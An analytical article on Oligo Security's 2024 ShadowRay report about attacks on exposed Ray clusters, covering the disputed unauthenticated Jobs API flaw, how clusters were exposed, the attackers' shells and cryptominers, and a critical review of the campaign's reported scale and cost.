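# ShadowRay: Oligo Security's March 2024 report on attacks against exposed Ray clusters

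## Ray's open job interface and the dispute over it, August 2023 to March 2024

ShadowRay is a campaign of attacks on computers running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python and AI work over many machines. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024 by the Israeli company Oligo Security, describes how attackers had been entering Ray systems over the internet for at least seven months. They installed programs that mine cryptocurrency and opened connections to run further commands. They could get in because the interface through which Ray accepts jobs required no password.

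### What Ray does with a job

The largest AI models do not fit in a single machine's memory. Ray lets a programmer write ordinary Python and run it on a group of machines, called a cluster, as if they were one system. Each machine is a node. One head node runs the processes that control the cluster, and any number of worker nodes do the computing. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, sells a hosted version and names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

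The head node also runs the dashboard, a web page and service that shows the cluster's machines and its running, finished and failed jobs, with their logs. By default, the dashboard listens on port 8265 (a port is a numbered entry point for network traffic). The Jobs API, the interface for submitting jobs to Ray, uses the same port.

A user submits a job by sending an ordinary web request to that port. The request contains a short set of named text fields. The most important, the entrypoint, holds a command for the operating system. The command usually starts a Python script, and the user sends the script's files along with it. Ray replies with an identifier, marks the job as pending, then starts the command on the cluster. If the script calls Ray's functions, Ray distributes parts of the work to other nodes. The user then requests the job's log from the same port and gets back whatever the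 command printed.

Ray never checks who is making a request. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) demonstrated the consequence by using the entrypoint to submit a standard Linux command that prints the machine's list of user accounts. Ray returned a job identifier and, on a second request, the list. It would have run any other command the same way. Ray's developers acknowledged this. On Ray's *Security* page, as it read in spring 2024, they wrote that Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence; S3 is Amazon's storage service).

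Two other ports gave the same access: 10001, for the Ray Client, and 52365, for a further interface. Ray had an optional mode in which both ends of a connection identify themselves by certificate, but Bishop Fox found no way for an administrator to give some users fewer rights than others, such as permission to view the dashboard without running anything. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes hold full permissions over the customer's virtual machines and S3 storage, so an intruder who obtains a node's credentials can move beyond the cluster to the rest of the account.

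### Five flaws and four fixes

Bishop Fox's researchers found the open interface on 22 August 2023 and reported it privately to Anyscale on 28 August, along with two other flaws. Anyscale acknowledged the report the next day. Two contributors to huntr, a programme run by the security company Protect AI that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI tools, had already reported the other two flaws. Sierra Haex sent huntr two reports about the missing authentication itself, which were closed because Anyscale held that Ray was behaving as designed. On 30 August, Haex also reported a variant affecting port 52365 to huntr.

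Protect AI (2023) published its findings in November, after giving the maintainers of each tool at least 45 days' notice. It also released a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. The module ran commands through the open job interface, but Protect AI did not list the lack of authentication as a flaw. Bishop Fox published its own findings on 27 November. Someone had probably been using the interface for months by then, since Oligo later traced the first signs of attack to 5 September.

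These events led to five entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of numbered security flaws. The table draws on the one-line descriptions in Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > RAY Project* and on Bishop Fox's advisory.

| Number | What an attacker could do without logging in | After Ray 2.8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Hide a command in a web address and have the dashboard run it | Fixed |
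| CVE-2023-6020 | Read any file on the server through the folder for the dashboard's static files | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-6021 | Read any file on the server through the interface for logs | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-48023 | Make the dashboard fetch any web address on the attacker's behalf (server-side request forgery) | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-48022 | Submit jobs, and so run any command | Unchanged and disputed |

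Anyscale released Ray 2.8.1 on 1 December 2023. Two of the four fixes had gone into the code before the flaws became public.

Bishop Fox at first swapped the last two numbers in the table and corrected the mistake on 4 December. Press coverage had already repeated the error. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023) contains the swapped numbers, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Found in Ray AI Framework* carries a correction.

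In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, described the job interface correctly but still classified the flaw as CWE-918, server-side request forgery. The correct class is CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function, which Bishop Fox had given it. In September 2026, GitHub's advisory, which Google's database reproduces as OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), listed CWE-918 and a second class that is not CWE-306 either. The swap of November 2023 is the likely cause, though none of the records gives a reason. The error is more a nuisance than a danger because the description and severity score are sound, but anyone who sorts flaws by class will not find this one under missing authentication.

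### Anyscale's case for leaving the door unlocked

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), a blog post of 30 November, argues from the premise that Ray's purpose is to run other people's code. The company described its product as offering "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". Remote code execution is the ability to run one's own commands on someone else's machine over a network, and security researchers normally count it among the worst things a flaw can allow.

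Anyscale concluded from this that none of the reported flaws was a vulnerability. CVE-2023-6019, for example, involved a command hidden in a web address. Anyone who could send that address to the dashboard could also submit the same command as a job, which Ray allowed by design, so the flaw gave them no new power. Anyscale fixed it as a bug, but did not consider the missing authentication a bug at all.

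The argument also depends on nobody untrusted being able to reach the dashboard. Anyscale assumed this by placing Ray's security boundary, the line between trusted and untrusted parties, outside the cluster. The cluster's operator has to enforce that boundary with firewalls and private networks that keep out machines on the public internet.

Anyscale wrote that it had seriously considered also adding authentication, but held back for fear that users would rely on it and neglect network security, leaving them with only "the facade of security". It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence, but gave no date. Ray did not get the feature until version 2.52.0, which introduced token authentication. Oligo Security reported a more practical reason for the delay: authentication was complex to build and might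 break existing users' programs.

The reasoning is consistent and hard to fault on a properly closed network, because a person whom the operator trusts to run code gains nothing from a flaw that lets them run code. But the argument depends on the network being closed. On an open network, a password would have been the only remaining barrier. The worry about false assurance is also much weaker there, because the operator of an exposed cluster already believes it is safe and has no barrier. Exposing a cluster would still have been unwise with a password, but the password would have stopped a stranger who knew only the cluster's address.

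Closing the network is also harder for users than the argument implies. Berenice Flores Garcia of Bishop Fox told Dark Reading that an attacker needs only some basic Python and access to the ports, from the internet or from a local network. Users must therefore also protect the cluster from any compromised laptop in the same office. And the person running Ray may not control the network. In a forum thread, *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user of Ray 2.6 understood that any computer could run code on the cluster. But setting firewall rules required administrator rights, which this user did not have, and knowing which ports to protect. The industry experts whom Oligo Security asked about the matter, however, did not know about the Jobs API in the dashboard or the CVE.

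The two sides barely differed on the remedy. Bishop Fox advised users to run Ray on an isolated network and, if anyone outside it needed the dashboard, to put a proxy that requires a login in front of it. The two sides disagreed about who is at fault when a user does neither.

### How clusters came to be exposed

Oligo Security wrote that the dashboard "always binds on 0.0.0.0" and that official deployment guides encourage people to set it up this way. An Anyscale spokesperson replied, in a statement of 28 March 2024 in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), that the vulnerability does not affect a default installation of Ray or one that follows the documentation. These claims can be at least partly settled by checking Ray's documentation.

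The address a program listens on determines which machines can connect to it. A program that listens on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. One that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all the machine's network interfaces, including any public one that a firewall doesn't block.

For a plain installation Anyscale is right and Oligo's "always" is wrong. In Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*, the reference for the command that starts Ray, the default in April 2024 was 127.0.0.1. The page that Oligo cited in support of its claim, Ray's introduction to the dashboard, has the same local address for a cluster on a laptop. On rented virtual machines, too, a user must normally take an additional step to see the dashboard from elsewhere, and Ray includes a command that forwards it to the user's own machine without opening the port to anyone else. (Localhost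 is not perfect protection. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* concerns a later flaw through which a malicious website could reach a developer's Ray by way of the browser.)

A container is an isolated environment with its own network interfaces, so a dashboard that listens only on the container's localhost cannot be reached from outside. Ray's documentation therefore made the host setting mandatory in Docker, the common container software, and gave 0.0.0.0 as the example. Whether the internet can then reach the dashboard depends on which ports the user tells Docker to publish and on the network around the machine.

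Oligo's complaint is strongest for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. In the guide to KubeRay, the tool for operating Ray on Kubernetes, Ray's developers recommended 0.0.0.0 for the head node in most cases. But this setting alone exposes nothing to the internet. The guide's example placed the dashboard behind a ClusterIP service, which only programs inside the same Kubernetes cluster can reach. ClusterIP is also the default in KubeRay's *RayCluster* installation template. To make the dashboard reachable from outside the cluster, a user has to pick a different service type or set up a gateway for outside traffic. Alibaba Cloud tells its customers not to change the type to LoadBalancer, because the dashboard has no authentication.

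Ray's documentation did include one command that could expose the job interface to the whole internet. On the page about configuring the dashboard, Ray's developers warned in a box marked "Danger" against exposing it publicly without authentication. Further down the same page, they gave a command for viewing the dashboard from outside Kubernetes. The command included the address 0.0.0.0, which opens port 8265 on every network interface of the machine where the user runs it, and the comment underneath suggested visiting the dashboard at the address of the user's virtual machine. A note advised against using this method in production, but a developer trying out Ray could still expose the job interface by running the command as printed on a rented machine with a public address and a permissive firewall. By late 2026, Ray's developers had removed 0.0.0.0 from the command.

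Anyscale's statement is therefore accurate for default installations but too generous about documented ones. Neither company published a breakdown of the hacked clusters by cause, so it is unknown how many were exposed in each way. Oligo Security also blamed ready-made deployment templates on GitHub, some of which still ran old versions of Ray. Anyscale called the clusters misconfigured, but its spokesperson conceded that not every user follows the instructions. In March 2024, Anyscale released a script that checks from outside whether a cluster's ports are open. The company noted that a clean result does not guarantee that Ray is unreachable, because a firewall may route another public port to it.

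### What the "disputed" tag did

The record for CVE-2023-48022 has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and has been tagged "disputed" because Anyscale contested it. The tag means only that a party questions whether the reported behaviour is a vulnerability. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, does not decide who is right, and the record stays published. Rejection is a separate state, as board members of the programme explain in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the podcast We Speak CVE. Few disputes end in rejection. For 2023, runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counts 126 records still in dispute and 17 that went from disputed to rejected.

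Some software that reads the catalogue treated disputed records as if they had been rejected. Many companies look for known flaws with scanners that list the packages in a program and look each one up in a database. One such database is OSV, which Google runs for open-source software. It had no entry for the flaw when Oligo checked in March 2024. Jonathan Leitschuh (2025) explains in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* that OSV's conversion program treated every disputed record as withdrawn, to spare users false alarms. The engineer who wrote the program later acknowledged that he had mixed up "disputed" with "rejected". After Leitschuh raised the case in August 2025, Google's team corrected the program and more than 500 missing entries appeared. GitHub's advisory feed had the same gap, and GitHub did not review its own entry for the flaw until 30 September 2025.

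Downstream suppliers had to decide for themselves. Chainguard, which sells hardened software packages, reached different conclusions for two builds of vLLM, a program for running language models. Chainguard's *CGA-6v3r-ch3m-465f* lists one build as "Not affected" and copies Anyscale's position as the explanation. Chainguard's *CGA-49f8-3xr9-jgmp* lists another as "Fix not planned", with the remark that Ray provides no authentication.

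Oligo Security calls this kind of flaw a shadow vulnerability, meaning that attackers can exploit it but scans of code and packages don't detect it. The idea suits Oligo, which sells tools for monitoring software as it runs, but the gap in OSV was real. That gap explains less than Oligo suggests, because a missing database entry keeps a security team unaware of the flaw but does not open a port. A complete database would not have told the team much either, since the danger lies in the network around Ray and a package scanner checks only version numbers. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry the database now has, lists only the two affected versions in Bishop Fox's advisory, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although Ray 2.8.1 and many later releases accepted jobs from strangers in the same way. GitHub's entry covers every release up to 2.49.2, so it raises the same alert for a cluster on the open internet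 as for one behind a sound firewall.

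## What Oligo found on the hacked clusters

The traces of the attacks on Ray were on running machines, so a package scanner could not have revealed them. Avi Lumelsky, Guy Kaplan and Gal Elbaz wrote Oligo's report on the attacks, which came out on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Lumelsky and Kaplan are security researchers. Elbaz, Oligo's cofounder and chief technology officer, told Forbes that the attacks were still going on, according to Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*.

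The researchers concluded that companies should monitor their running systems continuously. Oligo sells such monitoring, which is a reason to check the researchers' interpretations. Their basic observations are harder to doubt, since a mining command in a cluster's job history is good evidence that someone submitted it.

### What the researchers looked at

Anyone who can open an exposed dashboard can read the cluster's job history, including any jobs that attackers have submitted. These histories are Oligo Security's best evidence because they contain the attackers' own commands. Oligo also published screenshots of running miners, open connections to outside machines, and passwords in the settings of Ray processes. It looked up an attacker on a mining pool's public leaderboard and consulted scan records, which show how long an internet address has been answering on a given port.

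Some screenshots show the output of commands run inside a machine, such as one that lists its graphics processors (GPUs). Oligo did not explain whether its researchers ran these commands themselves or read the output in the log of someone else's job. It also published selected screenshots rather than the findings for each cluster, so an outsider cannot tell how common any one finding was.

There is little independent confirmation of Oligo's findings. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by a US non-profit, lists ten techniques for this campaign in its entry *ShadowRay* (2024), but cites Oligo's report for every one. Anyscale told TechTarget that it knew of no customer who had reported related malicious activity (*Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*). But Anyscale's customers use a hosted platform that authenticates requests, so they were not the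 likely victims. The company later told Help Net Security that it had received no reports from users of Ray either. This is weak evidence against Oligo's findings, since users who had not noticed a miner on their cluster would not have reported it.

### From an open port to a miner

Oligo showed the steps of the attack in separate screenshots and did not follow one cluster from beginning to end. The order of the steps is therefore a reconstruction, and some attackers may not have taken every step.

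An attacker first has to find clusters that will run a stranger's job. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes this step as a scan of public internet addresses for Ray dashboards. Oligo found traces of a further test in a job history. The attackers had submitted a short Python program that only looked up a domain name. The name belonged to a public server of Interactsh, a free tool that security testers use to check whether a command they sent has run. Interactsh notifies its user as soon as a machine looks up such a name. The attackers thus learned that the cluster had run their program, and the cluster's address, without setting up their own server.

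The attackers had encoded the program in base64, which turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. MITRE ATT&CK describes the code as encrypted, which is too strong, because anyone can decode base64 without a key. The encoding still hides the domain name from anyone skimming the job history.

The attackers next opened a reverse shell, in which the compromised machine connects to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. A shell shows the output immediately, so it is easier to use for exploring an unfamiliar machine than jobs, which require the attacker to submit each command and then fetch its log. A reverse shell can also get past the many firewalls that block incoming traffic but let machines connect outwards. The attackers' jobs used a standard Python module to make the connection behave like an ordinary terminal. At least one shell ran through a tunnel, a relay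 between the cluster and the attacker's machine.

Oligo found shells in the job histories and others that were still open. It described them as a way for the attackers to keep their access. A shell ends when the connection breaks or the machine restarts, but as long as the port stayed open, an attacker could submit another job to get a new one.

Some attackers then tried to become root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine. They downloaded a script freely available on GitHub. None of the 59 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many engines, flagged it. The script tried to use sudo, the usual command for running something as root, but sudo was missing from the machine. Oligo did not report that the attempt succeeded.

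On many clusters, Ray was already running as root, so the attackers didn't need to escalate their privileges. The job histories show that attackers several times printed the file in which Linux stores users' password hashes. Linux normally lets only root read that file, so these jobs must have had root privileges from the start. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that can't be reversed directly, but an attacker can guess passwords, scramble each guess and compare the result with the stored hash.

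Finally, the attackers installed cryptominers. Oligo found three kinds:

- XMRig, the one it showed most often. Some copies ran only in memory and left no file on the disk.
- NBMiner, which attackers downloaded and ran in the background.
- A miner written in Java for the cryptocurrency Zephyr.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to trace than most intrusions. Miners usually join a pool, whose members combine computing power and share the proceeds, so the command that starts a miner has to specify the pool and the account to credit. Anyone who can list the machine's processes can read that command. Oligo traced one to a Zephyr pool, where the account ranked 148th of 3,216 miners, within the top 5 per cent.

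That rank is decent evidence of a substantial operation, at least by the pool's standards. The attackers' earnings cannot be worked out from it, and Oligo did not say how many coins the account had received. Oligo also did not show that all the computing power behind the account came from Ray clusters. Some may have come from other hacked machines or the attackers' own.

### When the attacks began

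Oligo wrote that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for the previous seven months and that some machines had been compromised for "at least 7 months". Its earliest evidence is from 5 September 2023, 203 days (a little over six and a half months) before it published the report, so "nearly seven months" would have been accurate.

Oligo gave two accounts of what happened on 5 September. Under one screenshot, it wrote that someone had executed a reverse shell on that date, the oldest its researchers had seen on a Ray cluster. Elsewhere, it wrote that the first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, and that "the IP" had been accepting connections on "the target port" since 5 September.

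The second statement is poor evidence of a break-in. Oligo did not specify whether the address belonged to the cluster or to the attackers. If it was the cluster's, the scan record shows only that the cluster was exposed, and a port can be open for months before anyone abuses it. If it was the attackers', the record shows that their server was ready. Oligo itself concluded from the scan record only that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public.

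The reverse shell is much better evidence because somebody ran it, but it is a single record, and a security tester could have left it. Oligo published no other dated event from the five and a half months between that shell and the first miner. It is therefore an inference that attackers occupied any machine continuously for seven months. The attacks could also have begun before Oligo's earliest evidence, because the researchers could not have read the job history of a cluster shut down before early 2024.

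Other sources do not settle when the attacks began. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* and MITRE ATT&CK both give September 2023, but they took that date from Oligo. The security company TXOne Networks, which records attacks with its own sensors, saw its first attempts on the job interface in April and May 2024, after Oligo's report. There were few, and most tried to open reverse shells. Sensors record only attacks aimed at them, so this neither refutes nor supports an earlier start.

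If the September date is right, the first known shell came eight days after Bishop Fox privately reported the missing authentication to Anyscale. The attacker need not have learned of the flaw from a leak, because Ray's public documentation explained how to submit a job, and an attacker who tried it would have noticed that no password was required. Oligo told TechTarget that it did not consider the flaw a zero-day. The term usually means a flaw that attackers exploit before the developer knows about it, and Anyscale knew about this one by 5 September.

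### One group or several

Oligo believed that the attackers were "probably part of a well-established hacking group" because of the scale of the attacks and "the chain of events". It told TechTarget that it had also noticed the same techniques and attackers in several environments.

Scale is weak evidence here, because the break-in takes a single web request, which one person with a script can send to every address on the internet. The shared techniques are not much better as evidence, because the tools (XMRig, Interactsh and a script from GitHub) were free and public. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed a later campaign to entirely new attackers, even though they also used Interactsh to test clusters.

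A wallet, account name or server that turned up on many clusters would be stronger evidence of a single group. Oligo published one Zephyr wallet and one email address, both from the logs of a compromised machine, and three server addresses that shells connected to. It may well have seen them repeatedly, but it did not report how many clusters each appeared on. The miners also used pools run by several operators, which would fit either one group that spread its earnings or several separate groups. Oligo wrote of mining "campaigns", in the plural.

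Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* noted this in its coverage of the report, and six months later MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) still referred to "unknown attackers". Some of the clusters probably had an intruder in common, but it is only a guess that one established group was behind the whole campaign.

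### What lay open on the machines

The mining used up the victims' computing power, but the secrets on the clusters could have led to greater losses. AI programs constantly use other services to fetch data from a database, download a model or charge a customer. These services require passwords and tokens, which developers often store in environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Oligo found such secrets in the environment variables of Ray processes. It also found command histories on many machines, which can contain passwords because people sometimes type them as part of a command.

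An intruder could use passwords for production databases, which a company's live services depend on, to copy all the data without attracting attention. On some machines, an intruder could also have changed the data, or encrypted it and demanded a ransom.

An attacker who finds a private SSH key may be able to log in to other machines. SSH is the standard way to log in to Linux machines remotely, and a private key takes the place of a password. Companies often create many cloud machines from one template, and all of them may accept the same key. In one case, Oligo found a key that gave access to every machine in a cluster on Amazon's cloud.

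The harm that a token can do depends on the service:

- With an OpenAI token, an intruder could run models at the victim's expense.
- With a Stripe token, an intruder could sign payments and drain the account.
- With a Slack token, an intruder could read a company's messages, or post to some channels under its name.
- With a Hugging Face token, an intruder could read a company's private models on that site, where developers share models. The tokens that Oligo found also allowed their holder to overwrite models, so an altered version could have reached everyone who downloaded the model afterwards.

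In a statement quoted by Audacy, Slack's spokesperson called the affair "an unfortunate incident" and expressed sympathy for any affected customers. She did not confirm in that statement that anyone had used a stolen token.

Oligo also reported access to accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Lambda Labs, and said that many clusters ran as root. Root gives an intruder control of one machine, but what that machine can do in the cloud account depends on the rights its owner gave it. Where those rights were broad, an intruder could have reached customer databases, source code and stored secrets. On one system, KubeRay had administrator permissions over Kubernetes, which an intruder could have used to tamper with other programs running there and read their secrets.

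Intruders could reach models and datasets because a cluster needs access to them to train or run a model. The files are on the cluster's disks or in remote storage that the cluster can open. They include the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies a private model's weights has in effect taken the model. An intruder could also interfere with training to produce a model that misbehaves. One of Oligo's screenshots shows a model answering a user's query in real time, where an intruder could have changed the question or the answer. Oligo found live work of this kind at medical companies, video analytics companies and universities, but it did not report any altered models or copied files.

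### What the attackers did with it

Oligo did not consistently distinguish access from theft. It wrote that a trove of sensitive information "has been leaked", but then used "could" for nearly every item in it. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz went further and wrote that the 2024 attackers had used the servers to "steal secrets, and exfiltrate data from live AI workloads", but they offered no new evidence. MITRE ATLAS more carefully separates what the researchers found from what attackers could have done, although it repeats Oligo's mistaken statement that Ray's dashboard listens on all network interfaces by default.

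The table sorts Oligo's findings in the same way.

| Target | Seen being done | Within the intruders' reach | Possible but not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Shells opened, miners run | Root's rights on many clusters | Ransomware |
| Passwords and keys | Password hashes read | Private SSH keys | Logins to further machines |
| Databases | Nothing reported | Passwords for production databases | Copied or altered data |
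| Outside services | Nothing reported | Tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack | Drained accounts, messages read, models replaced |
| Cloud and Kubernetes | Nothing reported | Broad rights on some systems | Stolen secrets, infected programs |
| Models and datasets | Nothing reported | Models in live use, stored files | Copied weights, altered models |

The gaps in the second column do not prove that nothing happened. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that it is impossible to know exactly what the attackers did with the sensitive information. This is partly because Ray's job history contains the job that opened a reverse shell but not necessarily what the attacker later typed into it, and because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The victims could have learned more from their own records at Stripe, OpenAI or Amazon, but Oligo did not say who they were.

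Lumelsky also called mining "one of the better-case scenarios", compared with someone altering the output of AI in sensitive applications. He is right that mining is less harmful, but the attackers whose purposes are clear wanted processors and could have mined just as well on a cluster that held no model.

### Warnings and advice

Oligo notified many companies and helped several close their clusters. It used OpenAI's bug bounty programme to report all the OpenAI tokens it had found. It also published the attackers' server addresses, mining pools, wallet, and file fingerprints so that other Ray users could search their own systems for them.

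Oligo repeated Bishop Fox's general advice to run Ray on a closed network and put a login proxy in front of it. It also advised users to have Ray listen on the address of a particular private network instead of 0.0.0.0, to read the documentation before trusting a default, and to monitor continuously for unusual behaviour. The advice to monitor is self-interested but sound, because a miner that keeps the processors busy and stays connected to a pool is easy to spot on a monitored machine.

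These measures protect a cluster that attackers have not yet entered. On a compromised cluster, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop a shell that connects outwards, and closing the port does not cancel copied tokens. The owner also has to rebuild the machines and replace every password, key and token that was on them, which Oligo's published list does not mention.

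## How large the campaign was and how it was reported, March and April 2024

Oligo gave several figures for the size of the campaign, in different units, some for clusters that attackers could reach and some for clusters they had entered. Two days after the report, Censys, a company that scans the internet, published *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), which lists 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard.

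### Addresses, clusters, servers and companies

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Exposed or compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security, report | "Thousands" | Ray servers | Compromised |
| Oligo Security, report | "Hundreds" | Clusters | Compromised |
| Oligo Security, report | "Thousands" in one place, "hundreds" in another | Companies | Exposed |
| Oligo to TechTarget | About 500 | Internet addresses | Exposed |
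| Oligo to Help Net Security | "Hundreds" in three weeks | Clusters, most with hundreds to thousands of servers | Compromised |
| Censys | 315 | Hosts with a Ray dashboard | Exposed |

The figures for addresses and clusters are roughly consistent. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that each cluster uses one public address, so about 500 exposed addresses would mean about 500 exposed clusters. The "hundreds" of compromised clusters fit within that number. Oligo also wrote that most of the clusters it had identified and reported already contained miners or reverse shells. It did not say whether these were the same 500 clusters, but if they were, attackers had entered more than 250 of them.

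Censys's count of 315 is unsurprisingly lower than Oligo's. Censys took a snapshot, whereas Oligo had been collecting addresses for weeks and had helped some owners close their clusters. Other owners may have closed theirs after reading the news.

Censys found a login page on 77 per cent of the hosts it counted, although Ray's dashboard had none. The page must have belonged to something else, perhaps another service on the same machine or a proxy in front of the dashboard. A host behind such a proxy would not have accepted a stranger's job, so the count of 315 may overstate the number of open clusters. Censys also ranked Afghanistan second among the affected countries, behind the Netherlands and ahead of the United States, but did not explain this unexpected order.

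The "thousands" of compromised servers must include machines behind the addresses Oligo saw, since there were only about 500 addresses. With 5,000 servers, for example, the 500 clusters would have had ten each on average. Oligo's description of the servers as "publicly exposed" is then imprecise, because a cluster's worker nodes need not face the internet.

Lumelsky's description of the clusters implies a much larger total. If attackers had entered only 200 clusters, and just over half of those held 200 servers each, they would have compromised more than 20,000 servers, which few people would describe as "thousands".

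According to Audacy, Oligo's researchers told Forbes that the three largest victims may have had "thousands of compromised machines". This could explain the discrepancy, since a few very large clusters could account for most of the servers while the rest were small. In that case, Lumelsky's "most" is doubtful. Lumelsky and Elbaz later recalled seeing a "few thousand" exposed Ray servers in 2024, which also supports the smaller total.

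Nobody counted the affected companies. Oligo told TechTarget that its 500 addresses "could equate to hundreds of organizations", but this is an estimate, since one company may run several clusters and one cluster may serve many customers. Oligo wrote "thousands of companies" in the opening summary of its report and "hundreds of companies" further down. The higher figure is not based on a count and is incompatible with 500 addresses, while the lower one is compatible.

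Anyscale said it had received no reports of attacks from users. It had no better estimate of the campaign's size, since people can run open-source software without contacting its developer. Ray's popularity doesn't show how many clusters were attacked either. TechTarget repeated Bishop Fox's figure of about 5 million downloads of Ray's Docker image, but automated systems may download the same image repeatedly, and most users presumably never open their dashboard to the internet.

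### Victims without names

Oligo Security named education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. Its report also listed medical companies, video analytics companies and "elite educational institutions", among others. It did not name any victims or break them down by sector, country or size.

Forbes gave slightly more detail about the victims. According to Audacy's account of the Forbes article, they included at least three "very well-known, large organizations" and dozens of smaller ones. Keeping the names private was reasonable while the attacks continued, since naming a victim might have led other attackers to a cluster that was still open. It also meant that reporters could not ask the victims what had happened.

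Some coverage used Ray's list of users to suggest possible victims. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* calls the affected parties "prominent" and names Amazon, OpenAI, Uber, Spotify, Netflix and LinkedIn as Ray users that may have been affected. Oligo's report mentioned Uber, Amazon and OpenAI only as Ray users, citing Anyscale. These attacks did not endanger companies that used Ray on a closed network.

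Audacy's headline has a related mistake, suggesting that hackers may have breached large organisations "through Slack and OpenAI". The attackers got in through Ray, where they could find Slack and OpenAI tokens, among other things. An OpenAI token on a hacked cluster is a sign that the cluster's owner was an OpenAI customer, not that OpenAI was breached.

### The estimate of almost a billion dollars

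Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth "almost a billion USD", based on the clusters it had observed in the previous few weeks. It published no list of the machines and no calculation. The only price it gave was for renting a GPU machine from Amazon on demand (by the hour, without a long contract), which could reach $858,480 a year.

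At $98 an hour, a machine costs about $858,000 for a year of 8,760 hours, so a billion dollars pays for about 1,165 machines for a year. But $98 was the top of the range, and Oligo did not say how many of the hacked machines cost that much. At an illustrative $3 an hour, a machine costs $26,280 a year, and a billion dollars pays for about 38,000 of them. For a billion dollars to pay for 5,000 servers for a year, the average price would have to be about $23 an hour.

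The estimate is therefore compatible with almost any reading of Oligo's other figures, from a little over a thousand of the most expensive machines to the tens of thousands of servers that Lumelsky's description of the clusters implies. Oligo also wrote that most nodes had GPUs, so some did not, and those would have been much cheaper.

It is also unclear what period the estimate covers. Oligo put it under a heading about the machines' "collective value", which could mean their purchase price, but the price beside it was a year's rent. If the $1 billion is a year's rent, the attackers used far less than that. Only 34 days passed between the first miner Oligo noticed and Oligo's report, and running every machine without a break for that long would have cost about $93 million in rent. Counting from the reverse shell of 5 September raises the figure to about $555 million, but that assumes, implausibly,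 that the attackers held all the machines from the first day.

None of these sums measures the victims' losses. A company that owns its machines, or has already rented them for the year, pays the same whether or not a miner is running. It loses the work that the miner displaced and the money it spends on cleaning up. A company whose cluster automatically rents extra machines when the existing ones are busy may get a larger bill, but only for the extra machines. The estimate also leaves out stolen data, which could have cost far more than the computing power.

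The rent also doesn't measure the attackers' income. Mining presumably earns less than the rent, since otherwise anyone could profit by renting machines at Amazon's list price and mining on them. The attackers may not have used the GPUs, which are the most expensive parts. The miner Oligo showed most often on Ray clusters was XMRig. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes an earlier campaign in which attackers ran XMRig on ordinary processors and a separate miner on GPUs. Elbaz told Forbes that the attackers were using the infrastructure "to make a lot of money", but Oligo gave no figure for their earnings.

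Reporters mostly repeated the estimate. The Record kept "nearly a billion dollars" but dropped the "might have been", and so described all the machines in the estimate as compromised. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* rounded it up to $1 billion. Techzine misread the price of one machine as the value of "multiple machines", but it was also the outlet that doubted the figures, writing that it was "not entirely convinced" of their relevance.

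### How "could" became "did"

Forbes published its article on 26 March, the day of Oligo's report, under the headline "Hackers Breached Hundreds Of Companies' AI Servers, Researchers Say". Ars Technica, The Register, TechTarget and VentureBeat followed on 27 March. The Forbes headline and the 27 March dates come from *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The Record had published its article by 28 March, when Censys quoted it.

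The outlets that questioned Oligo directly added the most information. Forbes obtained the remark about the three large victims, TechTarget the figure of 500 addresses, and Help Net Security the size of the clusters. Much of the other coverage retold Oligo's report and added Anyscale's position, so it is not further evidence of the attacks.

Headlines disagreed about the scale of the campaign. Forbes reported that hundreds of companies had been breached. Ars Technica wrote "Thousands of servers hacked", which matches Oligo's claim. The Register described "'Thousands' of firms" as vulnerable, with quotation marks around the number. SecurityWeek reported hundreds of clusters, which is the best supported of these figures.

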